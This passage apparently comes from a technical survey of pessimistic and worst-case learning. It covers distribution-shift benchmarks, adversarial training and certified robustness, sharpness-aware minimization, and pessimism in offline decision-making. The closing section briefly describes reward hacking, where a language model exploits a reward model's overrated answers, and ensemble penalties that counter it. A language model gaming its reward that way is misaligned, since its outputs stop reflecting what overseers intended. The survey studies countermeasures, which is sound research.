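The first and third terms measure the effect of changing only the inputs, while the middle term measures the effect of changing only the label probabilities for given inputs. Suppose the delivery firm expands to a second city, with a predictor that always predicts "on time". In the first city, 10% of day deliveries and 30% of night deliveries are late, and 10% of orders are for night delivery. In the second, 20% of day deliveries and 40% of night deliveries are late, and 50% of orders are for night delivery. The error rate rises from 12% to 30%, and the three terms are about 2, 10 and 6 points. More than half of the increase comes from deliveries being late more often at both times of day, which reweighting the inputs could not correct.

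Liu and colleagues found 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87% of these, changes in label probabilities accounted for more than half of the drop. They then compared the methods on seven pairs. The R² column shows how well a method's accuracy on the source predicted its accuracy on the target, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| Task | Source to target | Drop in points | Share from changed label probabilities | R² | DRO competitive? |
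|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 | No |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 | Yes |
| Length of taxi ride | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 | No |
| Severity of accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 | No |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 | No |
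| Income (constructed shift) | Younger to older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 | Yes |

Tree ensembles were competitive on six of the seven pairs, and DRO was competitive on three. The trees lost about as much accuracy as other methods when the data shifted, so their lead probably comes from fitting the source data better.

The low R² values are compatible with TableShift, where Gardner and colleagues pooled all 15 tasks and found a strong correlation (0.81) between accuracy on familiar and shifted data. Accuracy on both kinds of data is higher for easy tasks than for hard ones, so pooling produces a correlation even if the ranking of methods within each task is random. The WhyShift figures are more relevant to a user choosing among methods for one task.

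### Results from 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Liu and colleagues published an enlarged evaluation with eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 combinations of settings. Robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning mattered more than the shape or radius of the uncertainty set. For someone with tabular data and limited time, it therefore makes sense to try XGBoost before comparing divergences.

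The newest large benchmark does not include worst-case methods. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a collection of 142 datasets. In many of them, the test data come from later dates or from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. The 11 models tested include tree ensembles, conventional neural networks and tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables. The foundation models use a new table's labelled rows as context, without further training. They did best on small datasets and on those without a shift, and were competitive on data from later dates. Tree ensembles and conventional networks did better on new groups and on very large datasets.

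BeyondArena also changes how settings are chosen. If the test will use new groups, the validation data must contain whole groups that the model hasn't trained on, and if it will use later dates, the validation data are split by time. Earlier benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether shifted validation data help. In DomainBed, ordinary held-out examples usually worked better than holding out a whole domain, while Koh and colleagues found that a shifted validation set worked at least as well as an unshifted one. They suggest the number of domains as one reason for the difference. DomainBed's datasets have few domains, which can be as different as photographs and cartoons, so holding one out removes a lot of training data, and performance on it may not predict performance on another domain well.

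### Why pessimism gained so little

One explanation is that the real shift lies outside the uncertainty set. For group DRO, this is true almost by construction in most of WILDS, because its adversary can only mix the training domains and the test domains are new. On CivilComments, the test group also appears in the training data, and that is where group DRO beat ordinary training. This fits the explanation, but it isn't a controlled test because the datasets differ in many other ways.

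Worst-case training may not help even when its set of distributions roughly covers the shift. In TableShift, the gap between accuracy on familiar and shifted data was widest where label frequencies had changed most (a correlation of 0.71). Group DRO with the labels as groups guards against this kind of change, yet the methods for changed label frequencies often reduced accuracy on both kinds of data. Worst-case training may have prepared the model for a change in the wrong direction. The datasets also contain other kinds of shift, so the set probably didn't include the true target distribution.

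The WhyShift breakdown suggests that the relation between inputs and labels may also have changed. Liu and colleagues suspected that language explained the drop in accuracy of income predictions between California and Puerto Rico, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census records. The drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and target accuracy improved for all 22 methods. For South Dakota, the same feature made no significant difference. They also used a small decision tree to find the part of the data where the two places differed most, and 250 labelled examples from that part helped more than 250 random ones.

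This is the best-tested explanation for the drop in accuracy, but it doesn't explain when pessimism fails. DRO was competitive when changed label probabilities caused all of the drop, as with the taxi rides, and when they caused none of it, as with the younger and older workers. Methods that look for causal relations haven't solved the problem either. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found no way to use these methods to improve accuracy in new domains on tabular data, and concluded that such data are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions.

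A third possible explanation is that users choose the radius badly, but poor tuning can explain only part of DRO's deficit. When Liu and colleagues used labelled target data to choose settings for the Puerto Rico task, DRO improved markedly, but tree ensembles also improved substantially. Simulations by Li and colleagues show that setting the radius to the exact size of the shift does not guarantee a benefit. In their problem of stocking two products, DRO ordered more of the one with costlier shortages, which helped when demand rose for that product but could do harm when it rose for the other.

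Koh and colleagues give an example in which models do badly on some groups for reasons unrelated to shift. They trained models on New York police records to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. The models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups or locations didn't help, probably because their records were noisier. A worst-case method that gave them more weight would have improved predictions little.

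Zheng and Teng argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that ERM does better when the training domains differ greatly from each other. A network that has to fit very different domains may learn features that carry over to new ones, even without training against an adversary.

### What pretraining adds

Most networks in recent image benchmarks were pretrained on huge collections of pictures, which may include sketches and cartoons much like those in the test. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested the effect of pretraining by splitting DomainBed's test data according to how well pretraining had prepared the network for it. Recent methods excelled on the well-prepared part, but every method struggled on the rest. Much of the recent progress on DomainBed therefore seems to come from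 preserving what the network learned in pretraining. A full test of whether pretraining makes pessimism redundant would compare ERM and DRO with and without pretraining.

On tabular data, pretraining has raised scores without making models more robust. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pretrained models on three TableShift tasks. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. ROC-AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift. Models that scored higher on familiar data also tended to score higher on shifted data, but the gap between the two scores didn't close.

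Loza and colleagues also found that models pretrained on real tables had a slightly higher median score on shifted data than those pretrained on synthetic tables (about 0.78 against 0.77), but a larger average drop (0.019 against 0.012). This comparison is shaky because the paper groups TabFM with the models pretrained on real data but elsewhere describes its training data as synthetic, and because two of the nine models were too demanding to run on the largest task.

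### Where the benefit recurs

CivilComments is the clearest case of a benefit that other researchers have reproduced. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points over ERM in WILDS, and it also beat ERM in later tests by Idrissi and colleagues. As with the gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, the neglected group was small, was labeled in the training data, and determined the score.

Even then, an adversary isn't always necessary. IRM and CORAL reached about 66% on CivilComments, which Koh and colleagues attribute to their software sampling the minority group more often for those methods. Idrissi and colleagues also found that equal sampling did at least as well as group DRO on CivilComments.

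### Whether average accuracy is the right test

Defenders of worst-case methods reply that average accuracy on one chosen shift doesn't measure what these methods guarantee. A benchmark with a single test hospital tests only one distribution in the uncertainty set. As with the delivery firm, a limit on the worst case doesn't determine which method should predict better there.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore proposes looking at the whole range of results over many test domains. Its method, quantile risk minimization, chooses the predictor to

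minimize over θ the α-quantile, across domains, of the expected loss of θ.

When α is 0.5, this is the loss in the median domain, and as α approaches 1, it approaches the loss in the worst domain. The thesis compares the method with ERM on iWildCam and OGB-MolPCBA, which have many test domains. With large values of α, the method's highest loss in any test domain was less than half of ERM's, and its average loss was often lower too. On one of these datasets, ERM's average loss was 0.051 even though its loss in the worst domain was 16.04.

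These results are the best support for the defenders' reply, but they concern loss, which may fall because the model's mistakes are less confident, even if it makes no more correct predictions. The reply also doesn't explain all of the results in WILDS. The score for FMoW already measures performance on the worst region, the score for PovertyMap on the worse of urban and rural areas, and the score for Amazon on the reviewers for whom the model does badly. Group DRO still scored below ERM on all three.

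## What is gained by training against perturbed inputs or weights?

Two widely used worst-case methods guard against much smaller changes than the natural shifts in the last section. Adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who slightly alters each input, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) prepares it for slight changes to its weights. Adversarial training provides much of the intended protection but usually lowers ordinary accuracy. SAM often raises ordinary accuracy on images, but its theory doesn't explain why very well.

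### Finding the most harmful small change

For a linear classifier, the worst change to an input has a simple formula. Suppose the weights are (3, 4), the labels are +1 and −1, and the margin is the label times the score, so a negative margin is a mistake. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.1 can lower the margin by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. If the whole change can instead have a Euclidean length of at most 0.1, the most harmful change shifts the features by 0.06 and 0.08 and lowers the margin by 0.06 × 3 + 0.08 × 4 = 0.5. An example with a margin of 0.6 can therefore be misclassified under the first limit but not the second.

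The same two measures of weight size appeared as penalties in Wasserstein DRO, where the adversary had one budget for the whole sample. Here, each example has its own limit, so an example with a margin of 2 still has zero hinge loss after its margin falls by 0.7.

A neural network has no such formula, so the learner has to search for the worst change. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the usual objective, which is to

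minimize over θ the average over examples of [max over δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)],

where δ can change each colour value in an image by at most 8/255 of its full range. Their procedure for each training image is as follows.

1. Start from a small random change.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each colour value, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. Cut back any total change larger than 8/255.
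3. Repeat the second step until there have been ten such moves, then update the network's weights using the altered image.

This makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The search can also miss the worst change, so a low loss in training doesn't guarantee a low loss against a better attack. Researchers therefore test finished networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and RobustBench, a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness, ranks the results. In late 2020 its CIFAR-10 list included ClusTR, a published defence that had 91.0% accuracy on ordinary images but 0% under attack, no better than a network with no defence.

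### What can be proved

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any particular attack. It adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every feature, and the winning class has probability p. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer stays the same for every change of Euclidean length less than

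σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with probability p below it. The worst classifier for a given p has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. Moving the input a distance r towards that boundary lowers the winning probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is above one half as long as r is below the limit. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64.

In practice, p must be estimated by running the network many times for each prediction, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes of length up to 0.5. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a standard ImageNet input alters each value by about 0.33/255. RobustBench's ImageNet attacks can alter each value by 4/255, about twelve times as much, so certified and tested accuracies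 aren't directly comparable.

Robust learning can also need more examples than ordinary learning. Suppose each input has 10,000 features, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner with one training example can multiply it by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The margin on new inputs averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so mistakes are very rare. But the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can lower the margin by half that sum, about 20,300, which makes the classifier wrong almost every time. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise enough to bring the error rate under this attack below 1%. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in a model of this kind, the number of examples any method needs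 for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, even when one example is enough for ordinary accuracy.

Adversarial training, which minimizes the worst-case loss within a family of classifiers, can fail even with more examples. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) studies families with finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many points each family can label in every possible way. Such families are always robustly learnable, but for some of them the learner has to output a classifier from outside the family, such as a vote among several members.

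### Which losses stay consistent under attack

Like ordinary training, adversarial training needs a surrogate loss, but the convex losses that work for ordinary two-label classification can fail here. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a short proof of this, adapted from Meunier and colleagues.

Suppose both labels are equally likely for every input, and the inputs are so close together that the attacker can turn any of them into any other. The best possible error rate is one half, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer. A classifier with a score of 0.01 at one point and −0.01 everywhere else is always wrong under attack, because the attacker moves every positive example to a point with a negative score and every negative example to the one point with a positive score. Yet its log loss under attack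 is 1.007 bits, barely above the minimum of 1 bit. As the scores shrink towards zero, the loss approaches its minimum while the error rate stays at 100%.

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a loss φ avoids this problem for every data distribution exactly when some score s satisfies

½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) < φ(0).

In other words, when both labels are equally likely, some nonzero score must have a lower average loss than a score of zero. This is impossible with a convex loss, because the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is always at least φ(0). The hinge loss capped at 1 meets the condition, since a score of 1 gives an average loss of one half and a score of zero gives 1. But the cap makes the loss non-convex and therefore harder to minimize.

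Whether this failure occurs depends on the data. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* proves that, for inputs with a continuous distribution, a convex loss is consistent under attack if and only if the best classifier under attack is essentially unique. For two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell curves of equal width centred on 0 and 2, this condition holds if the attacker can move inputs by less than 1. Convex losses are also consistent if the distance between the two classes is more than twice the distance the attacker can move an input. Image classifiers trained with log loss may therefore avoid the problem when attacks are small, but nobody has a general test for whether they do.

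### Progress on the benchmark and its price

Robustness on CIFAR-10 has improved a great deal. The first three rows of this table come from RobustBench's 2020 list. The last comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones.

| CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
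| Best on the list in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Most robust in Bunzel's comparison | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Some of the early progress in adversarial training came from stopping it sooner. Accuracy on attacked test images often peaks partway through training and then falls, even as accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter called this robust overfitting in 2020 and found that stopping at the peak matched nearly all the improvements others had made to the method. Their early-stopped network scored 53.4% under attack on RobustBench, against 53.1% for TRADES, a well-known refinement of the training loss, but their network was also twice as wide.

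More training data also improves accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's own training set, and reached 74% accuracy on attacked images. They predict that accuracy would level off near 90% if current methods were scaled up. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ to train their best model. In a small study, they also found that people agreed with the original labels on only about 90% of the attacked images, because some no longer looked like the labelled object. A perfect score is therefore not a sensible goal for this benchmark.

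Bunzel measures how much ordinary accuracy these models lose. The last column uses only the 90 robust models whose architecture also has a published score with ordinary training.

| Dataset and largest change | Models | Average ordinary accuracy | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 |
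| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The training recipes differ, so these comparisons aren't controlled. They may understate the loss of accuracy, because some robust models used extra data and the ordinary ImageNet scores come from an older training recipe. The user also gives up the option of a better architecture. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in the comparison is 99.5% accurate, 5.9 points more than the most robust one.

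Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If the 99.5% model fails on every attacked image, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall once about 7% of images are attacked. For the 2018 network and the undefended one in the first table, the threshold is about 15%. Someone sorting holiday photographs won't see that many attacks, but a company filtering banned images might.

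### When attacked images improve ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training can raise accuracy on ordinary images if the network processes attacked images partly separately from ordinary ones. AdvProp, which Cihang Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains on both kinds. Networks usually rescale their internal signals using averages over each training batch, and AdvProp keeps separate averages for each kind of image. At test time, it uses only the averages for ordinary images. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, by 0.7 points. The gains were larger on harder test sets, at 6.5 points for blurred and otherwise corrupted images and 7.0 points for photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

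Adversarially perturbed images seem to work here as an unusually demanding form of data augmentation. The gain on ordinary ImageNet was small, and generating the perturbations required extra computation.

Robust networks can also be useful starting points for other tasks. In 2020, two groups, led by Hadi Salman and Francisco Utrera, found that networks adversarially trained on ImageNet often adapted better to new image tasks than ordinary ones, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. This may be because the features that survive an attack are more general. The benefit depends on the size of the attack used in training, because too large an attack removes useful detail.

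### Perturbing the weights instead

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, move the adversary from the inputs to the model. SAM aims to

minimize over w the maximum over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + e),

where w is the list of all the network's weights, L is the training loss and ρ is the radius. This favours flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in every direction. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.11 and a curvature of 4. With ρ = 0.05, the worst nearby losses are 0.10 + ½ × 100 × 0.05² = 0.225 and 0.11 + ½ × 4 × 0.05² = 0.115. ERM picks the first minimum and SAM the second.

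Each training step has two parts. SAM first calculates the gradient g of the loss and finds the approximately worst nearby weights by moving uphill:

e = ρ · g/‖g‖.

It then calculates the gradient again at w + e, returns to w, and takes an ordinary downhill step using this second gradient:

w ← w − η · ∇L(w + e),

where η is the step size. To a first approximation the loss changes by g·e, which is largest when e points along g. (If each weight could change by up to ρ, the worst move would be ρ in the direction of each gradient's sign, as with the linear classifier's inputs.) SAM ignores the way e itself depends on w, which avoids second derivatives. Even so, two gradients per step make training about twice as expensive.

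SAM consistently improved accuracy on image benchmarks. On a wide residual network with basic data augmentation, it cut the error rate from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. Foret and colleagues gave ordinary training twice as many passes over the data in these tests, so extra computing doesn't explain the difference. Their ImageNet results can also be used to check whether extra computing explains the gains.

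| Network | Passes over the data | Ordinary training, error | SAM, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 22.9% | 22.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 400 | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 200 | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 400 | 20.9% | 18.4% |

For a small network and a short run, SAM isn't worth the extra computation. ResNet-50 reaches a slightly lower error after 200 ordinary passes than after 100 passes with SAM, which take about the same computation. Training for longer than that reduces the error further with SAM, but not with ordinary training.

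### Does flatness explain the gains?

Foret and colleagues justify SAM with a PAC-Bayes bound in which the random classifier is the trained network with random changes to its weights. The proof replaces the average training loss over these changes with the worst case in a ball, which is higher except for rare large changes. It also assumes that random changes don't lower the expected loss on new data. The result is roughly

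loss on new data ≤ worst training loss within ρ + √(k · log(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²)/n),

for k weights and n examples. For a network with 36 million weights and 50,000 training images, the last term is below 1 only if the whole list of weights is less than 4% as long as ρ. Real networks are nowhere near that, so the bound says nothing about their error rates. It also gives no reason to prefer the worst change to a random one, since the proof starts from random changes.

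Some of Foret and colleagues' own results don't fit the theory either. The theorem concerns weight changes that raise the loss on the whole training set. SAM instead finds a separate change for each small batch, and sharpness measured per batch predicted performance on new data better than sharpness over the whole training set did. A more thorough search for the worst weights also left the CIFAR-10 error unchanged, although it should have helped if SAM worked by limiting the worst case.

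Flatness is also hard to define, because the same predictor can be flat or sharp depending on which weights represent it. Consider a network with two weights that predicts w₂ · max(0, w₁x), trained on one example with input 1 and outcome 1. Setting (w₁, w₂) to (1, 1) or (10, 0.1) gives the same prediction for every input, but the largest curvature of the squared loss is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second.

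Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2023 that sharpness didn't correlate well with performance on new data across modern networks, even when the measure corrected for this rescaling. Sharper networks sometimes did better on shifted data. In the same year, Wen and colleagues constructed problems in which some of the flattest networks predict badly, but sharpness-minimizing algorithms still find networks that predict well. Flatness alone can't explain that success, so something else about the path SAM takes must matter in those problems.

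### Results on language models

SAM has helped less with language models. Mastromichalakis (2026), in *Temperon*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 400 million tokens (word fragments). Compared with training without it, SAM lowered the loss on new text from 3.318 to 3.310 in natural-log units and increased training time by 73%. Using SAM only for the last 30% of training lowered the loss to 3.305 and increased training time by 23%. These differences come from single runs. When the model saw the same 20 million tokens 20 times, SAM raised the loss from 5.01 to 5.20, so it didn't protect against overfitting where protection would have been most useful.

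Mastromichalakis also failed to reproduce earlier gains from SAM in fine-tuning. On four language tasks with RoBERTa, an older language model, the average score over five runs per task was 80.5 without SAM and 79.5 with it. Smaller values of ρ eliminated this drop but never produced a gain.

SAM has a clearer benefit when somebody later changes the weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters and then fine-tuned them on new material, such as computer code. Fine-tuning usually makes a model worse at what it learned before. If it moves the weights by Δ, the original loss rises by about

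½ · Δ·HΔ,

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, so a flatter loss should mean less forgetting. In their main test, on a 60-million-parameter model, learning to predict code raised the original loss by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after SAM. The SAM models were no better before fine-tuning, and some were slightly worse.

Watts and colleagues then took an existing model with 1 billion parameters and trained it with SAM for a final 50 billion tokens. Its average benchmark score was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the ordinary version. After fine-tuning, it lost 31% less than the ordinary version on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on a set of instructions. The paper is inconsistent about whether SAM helped on a music dataset. When each weight was stored in four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run, the SAM model lost 40% less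 of its score.

In these tests, SAM achieved its objective of keeping the loss low when the weights change. Watts and colleagues confirmed that the loss was flatter in the directions that fine-tuning moved the weights. But they found that larger learning rates also made the loss flatter and reduced forgetting, without an adversary or a second gradient.

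## Does pessimism help when predictions are used to choose actions?

So far the delivery firm has only forecast whether orders will arrive on time. Suppose it now uses its records to choose a courier. One courier delivered 600 of 1,000 orders on time, and another delivered 7 of 10. The second has the higher estimated on-time rate, 0.70 against 0.60, but an estimate based on ten deliveries can easily be off by 15 percentage points.

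Choosing is harder than predicting because the option with the highest estimate is likely to have been overestimated, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The problem is worse when some options have less data than others. For example, among several couriers, the one with the fewest deliveries is the most likely to have a misleadingly good record.

A pessimistic firm ranks its options by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a penalty that shrinks as trials accumulate. With a penalty of 1/√n for n trials, the first courier scores 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57 and the second scores 0.70 − 0.32 = 0.38, so the firm switches to the first courier. This is the minimax game with an interval for each option, in which the firm picks the option whose worst plausible value is highest.

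By Hoeffding's inequality, a penalty of 1/√n leaves at most a 13.5% chance that a given option's lower bound is above its true value. A penalty of √(log(2k/δ)/(2n)) gives intervals that hold for all k options at once with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten couriers and 95% confidence, this penalty is about 1.73/√n.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes how badly choosing the option with the highest estimate can turn out. One option always pays 0.5 and makes up nearly all of the records. Every other option pays 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. If ten of these have a single trial each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them paid 1, and the rule then picks an option worth half as much as the best. With the penalty of 1/√n, where n is the option's number of trials, an option that paid 1 in its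 only trial scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the option that always pays 0.5 is chosen instead.

### What the data need to cover

The main guarantee for lower confidence bounds has a very short proof, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out in a footnote. Let b be the penalty for each option, and suppose every true value lies within b of its estimate. Then

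value of the chosen option ≥ its lower bound ≥ lower bound of the best option ≥ value of the best option − 2b(best).

The middle step holds because the rule picks the highest lower bound. The regret is therefore at most twice the penalty of the best option, whatever the other options' penalties are. The firm loses at most 0.06 if the courier with 1,000 deliveries is the better one, but the limit rises to a nearly useless 0.63 if the courier with ten deliveries is better. For the ordinary rule, the same argument gives a bound of b(best) + b(chosen), so any option with few trials can make the bound large, even if it isn't the best one.

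Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this to a series of decisions, such as a doctor adjusting a treatment over several visits. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. The learner has records of past decisions and their outcomes but can't try anything new. It works backwards from the last step. For each action, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts a penalty, and picks the action with the highest result. With high probability,

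V\*(x) − V(x) ≤ 2 · Σ_h E_π\*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)].

V\*(x) is the expected total reward of the best policy π\* starting from situation x, and V(x) is that of the learned policy. At step h, s_h is the situation and a_h is the action. The penalty Γ_h must be at least as large as the error in the estimated value for every situation and action at once. The expectation E_π\* averages only over the situations the best policy would reach and the actions it would take, so the data need to cover a good policy but not every policy the learner might consider. The theorem also requires the data to come from the environment where the learner will act, so it gives no guarantee if that environment changes.

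Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this coverage with a single number, C\*. It is the largest ratio between how often the best policy meets a situation and action and how often the data contain them, much like the largest importance weight under covariate shift. For a one-off choice among k options with N records, the expected regret is at most of the order of

√(C\* · log(2Nk)/N).

If the best option makes up a tenth of the records, C\* is 10 and N/C\* is roughly the number of times that option was tried. Much of the earlier theory required a similar ratio to stay bounded for every policy, which fails if the records omit even one bad action.

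When the people who made the recorded decisions chose the best option more than half the time, an even simpler rule can do better. The learner can pick the most common option and ignore the outcomes. If the best option makes up 80% of choices and there are 100 records, the chance that this rule fails is below one in a billion. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for a one-off choice, no single setting of the penalty is optimal both in this case and when the best option is rarer. But with two or more kinds of situation, the lower-confidence-bound rule is close to optimal at every level of coverage.

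### Optimists can be minimax optimal too

The guarantee doesn't prove that pessimism is the best rule. Xiao and colleagues study rules that pick the option with the highest

estimate + α/√n,

where a negative α is pessimistic, zero is the ordinary rule and a positive α is optimistic. They prove that all of these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α isn't too large in either direction. The worst-case regret is of order 1/√n for the option with the fewest trials, because no rule can learn more about that option than its few trials reveal.

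The rules do behave differently on particular problems. If the firm's records are mostly about good couriers, pessimism picks one of them, while optimism may pick an unknown courier who turns out to be bad. Optimism does better if the records are all about bad couriers, because it tries someone new. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best possible regret on every problem.

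Pessimism does better than the ordinary and optimistic rules when regret is measured against the difficulty of the problem. Xiao and colleagues measure that difficulty by the error a learner would make in estimating the best option's value if it were told which option is best. The pessimistic rule's regret exceeds this error by at most a logarithmic factor, while the regret of the other two rules can exceed it by any factor. Pessimism therefore makes good use of data that contain a lot of information about the best option. This standard suits records of decisions by competent people, such as a hospital's records of competent treatment, better than a log of random or poor choices.

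Suppose five of ten options, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the other five have one trial each. Optimism's regret bound is as low as pessimism's only if the five with unlimited data are exactly the five worst, a 1 in 252 chance. These are upper bounds rather than actual regret, but simulations showed a similar pattern. With two options, each rule did best about half the time, and as the number of options grew, pessimism did best on nearly every problem.

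### Tests on logged decisions

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some features, picks an action and learns only that action's loss. *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins, 2023) simulated such logs from four classification datasets of a million examples each, with 6 to 26 classes. A logging policy guessed a label for each example, and the log kept only the loss of that guess. The simulations varied the amount of data, the type of loss, the number of actions and the quality of the logging policy, giving 24 settings per dataset.

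The ordinary method estimates a policy's loss by importance weighting. It multiplies each recorded loss by π(a|x)/μ(a|x), the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the logging policy's. If a policy favours rarely logged actions, its estimate is very noisy, and it can look best by luck. Wang and colleagues tested two penalties intended to counter this.

The first, empirical Bernstein, grows with the variance of the weighted losses, like the variance penalty in small chi-square balls. It is slow to optimize and works only with policies that gradient methods can train. The second, which they introduced as pseudo-loss, adds a penalty of β/μ(a|x) to every action. The penalty is 100β for an action that the logging policy took 1% of the time and 2β for one it took half the time. The learner can then use any ordinary classification method that accepts a different loss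 for each action.

Pseudo-loss improved on no penalty by a median of 11.7%, and did better in 99.5% of the conditions. Empirical Bernstein improved the median by 19.1% where it could run. The table gives the average loss, multiplied by 100, on two of the datasets, with a good logging policy that took a random action 10% of the time.

| Dataset | Estimate of loss | No penalty | Pseudo-loss | Empirical Bernstein |
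|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Importance weighting | 45.5 | 31.6 | 32.4 |
| Letter | Weighting plus a model of the losses | 43.1 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| PenDigits | Importance weighting | 26.4 | 22.0 | 20.4 |
| PenDigits | Weighting plus a model of the losses | 21.3 | 18.5 | 15.7 |

The gains carried over to actions on a continuous scale, such as prices. On five regression datasets, pseudo-loss had a median improvement of 12%.

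These gains are much more consistent than those of worst-case methods on naturally shifted data. One likely reason is that the learner causes the shift itself by choosing different actions from the logging policy. Because the learner is given how often that policy took each action, the penalty can target the actions with too little data. Someone training a tumour classifier, by contrast, doesn't know how the next hospital's data will differ. But the simulations were also easier than practice, because the logging probabilities were exactly right and every action had some chance of appearing in the log. Wang and colleagues recommend always using pessimism for this task, though they accept that their results may not carry over to production systems.

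### Pessimistic reward models

Developers face a similar problem when they train a language model to produce answers that score well on a reward model. The reward model learned from a limited set of human comparisons, so it overrates some answers, and training makes the language model more likely to give them, which is called reward hacking. Developers usually limit this with a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. The penalty keeps the language model close to answers that the reward model has probably judged correctly.

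Pessimism instead lowers the score itself wherever the reward model is unsure. *RewardUQ* describes ensembles as the predominant way to measure this uncertainty (*RewardUQ* (2026) lists several alternatives). A developer trains several reward models and looks at how much their scores differ. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining the scores are versions of one formula:

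pessimistic reward = −β log(average of exp(−r/β)).

An adversary may shift weight towards the lower scores but incurs a penalty of β for each unit of KL divergence. The result approaches the plain average as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

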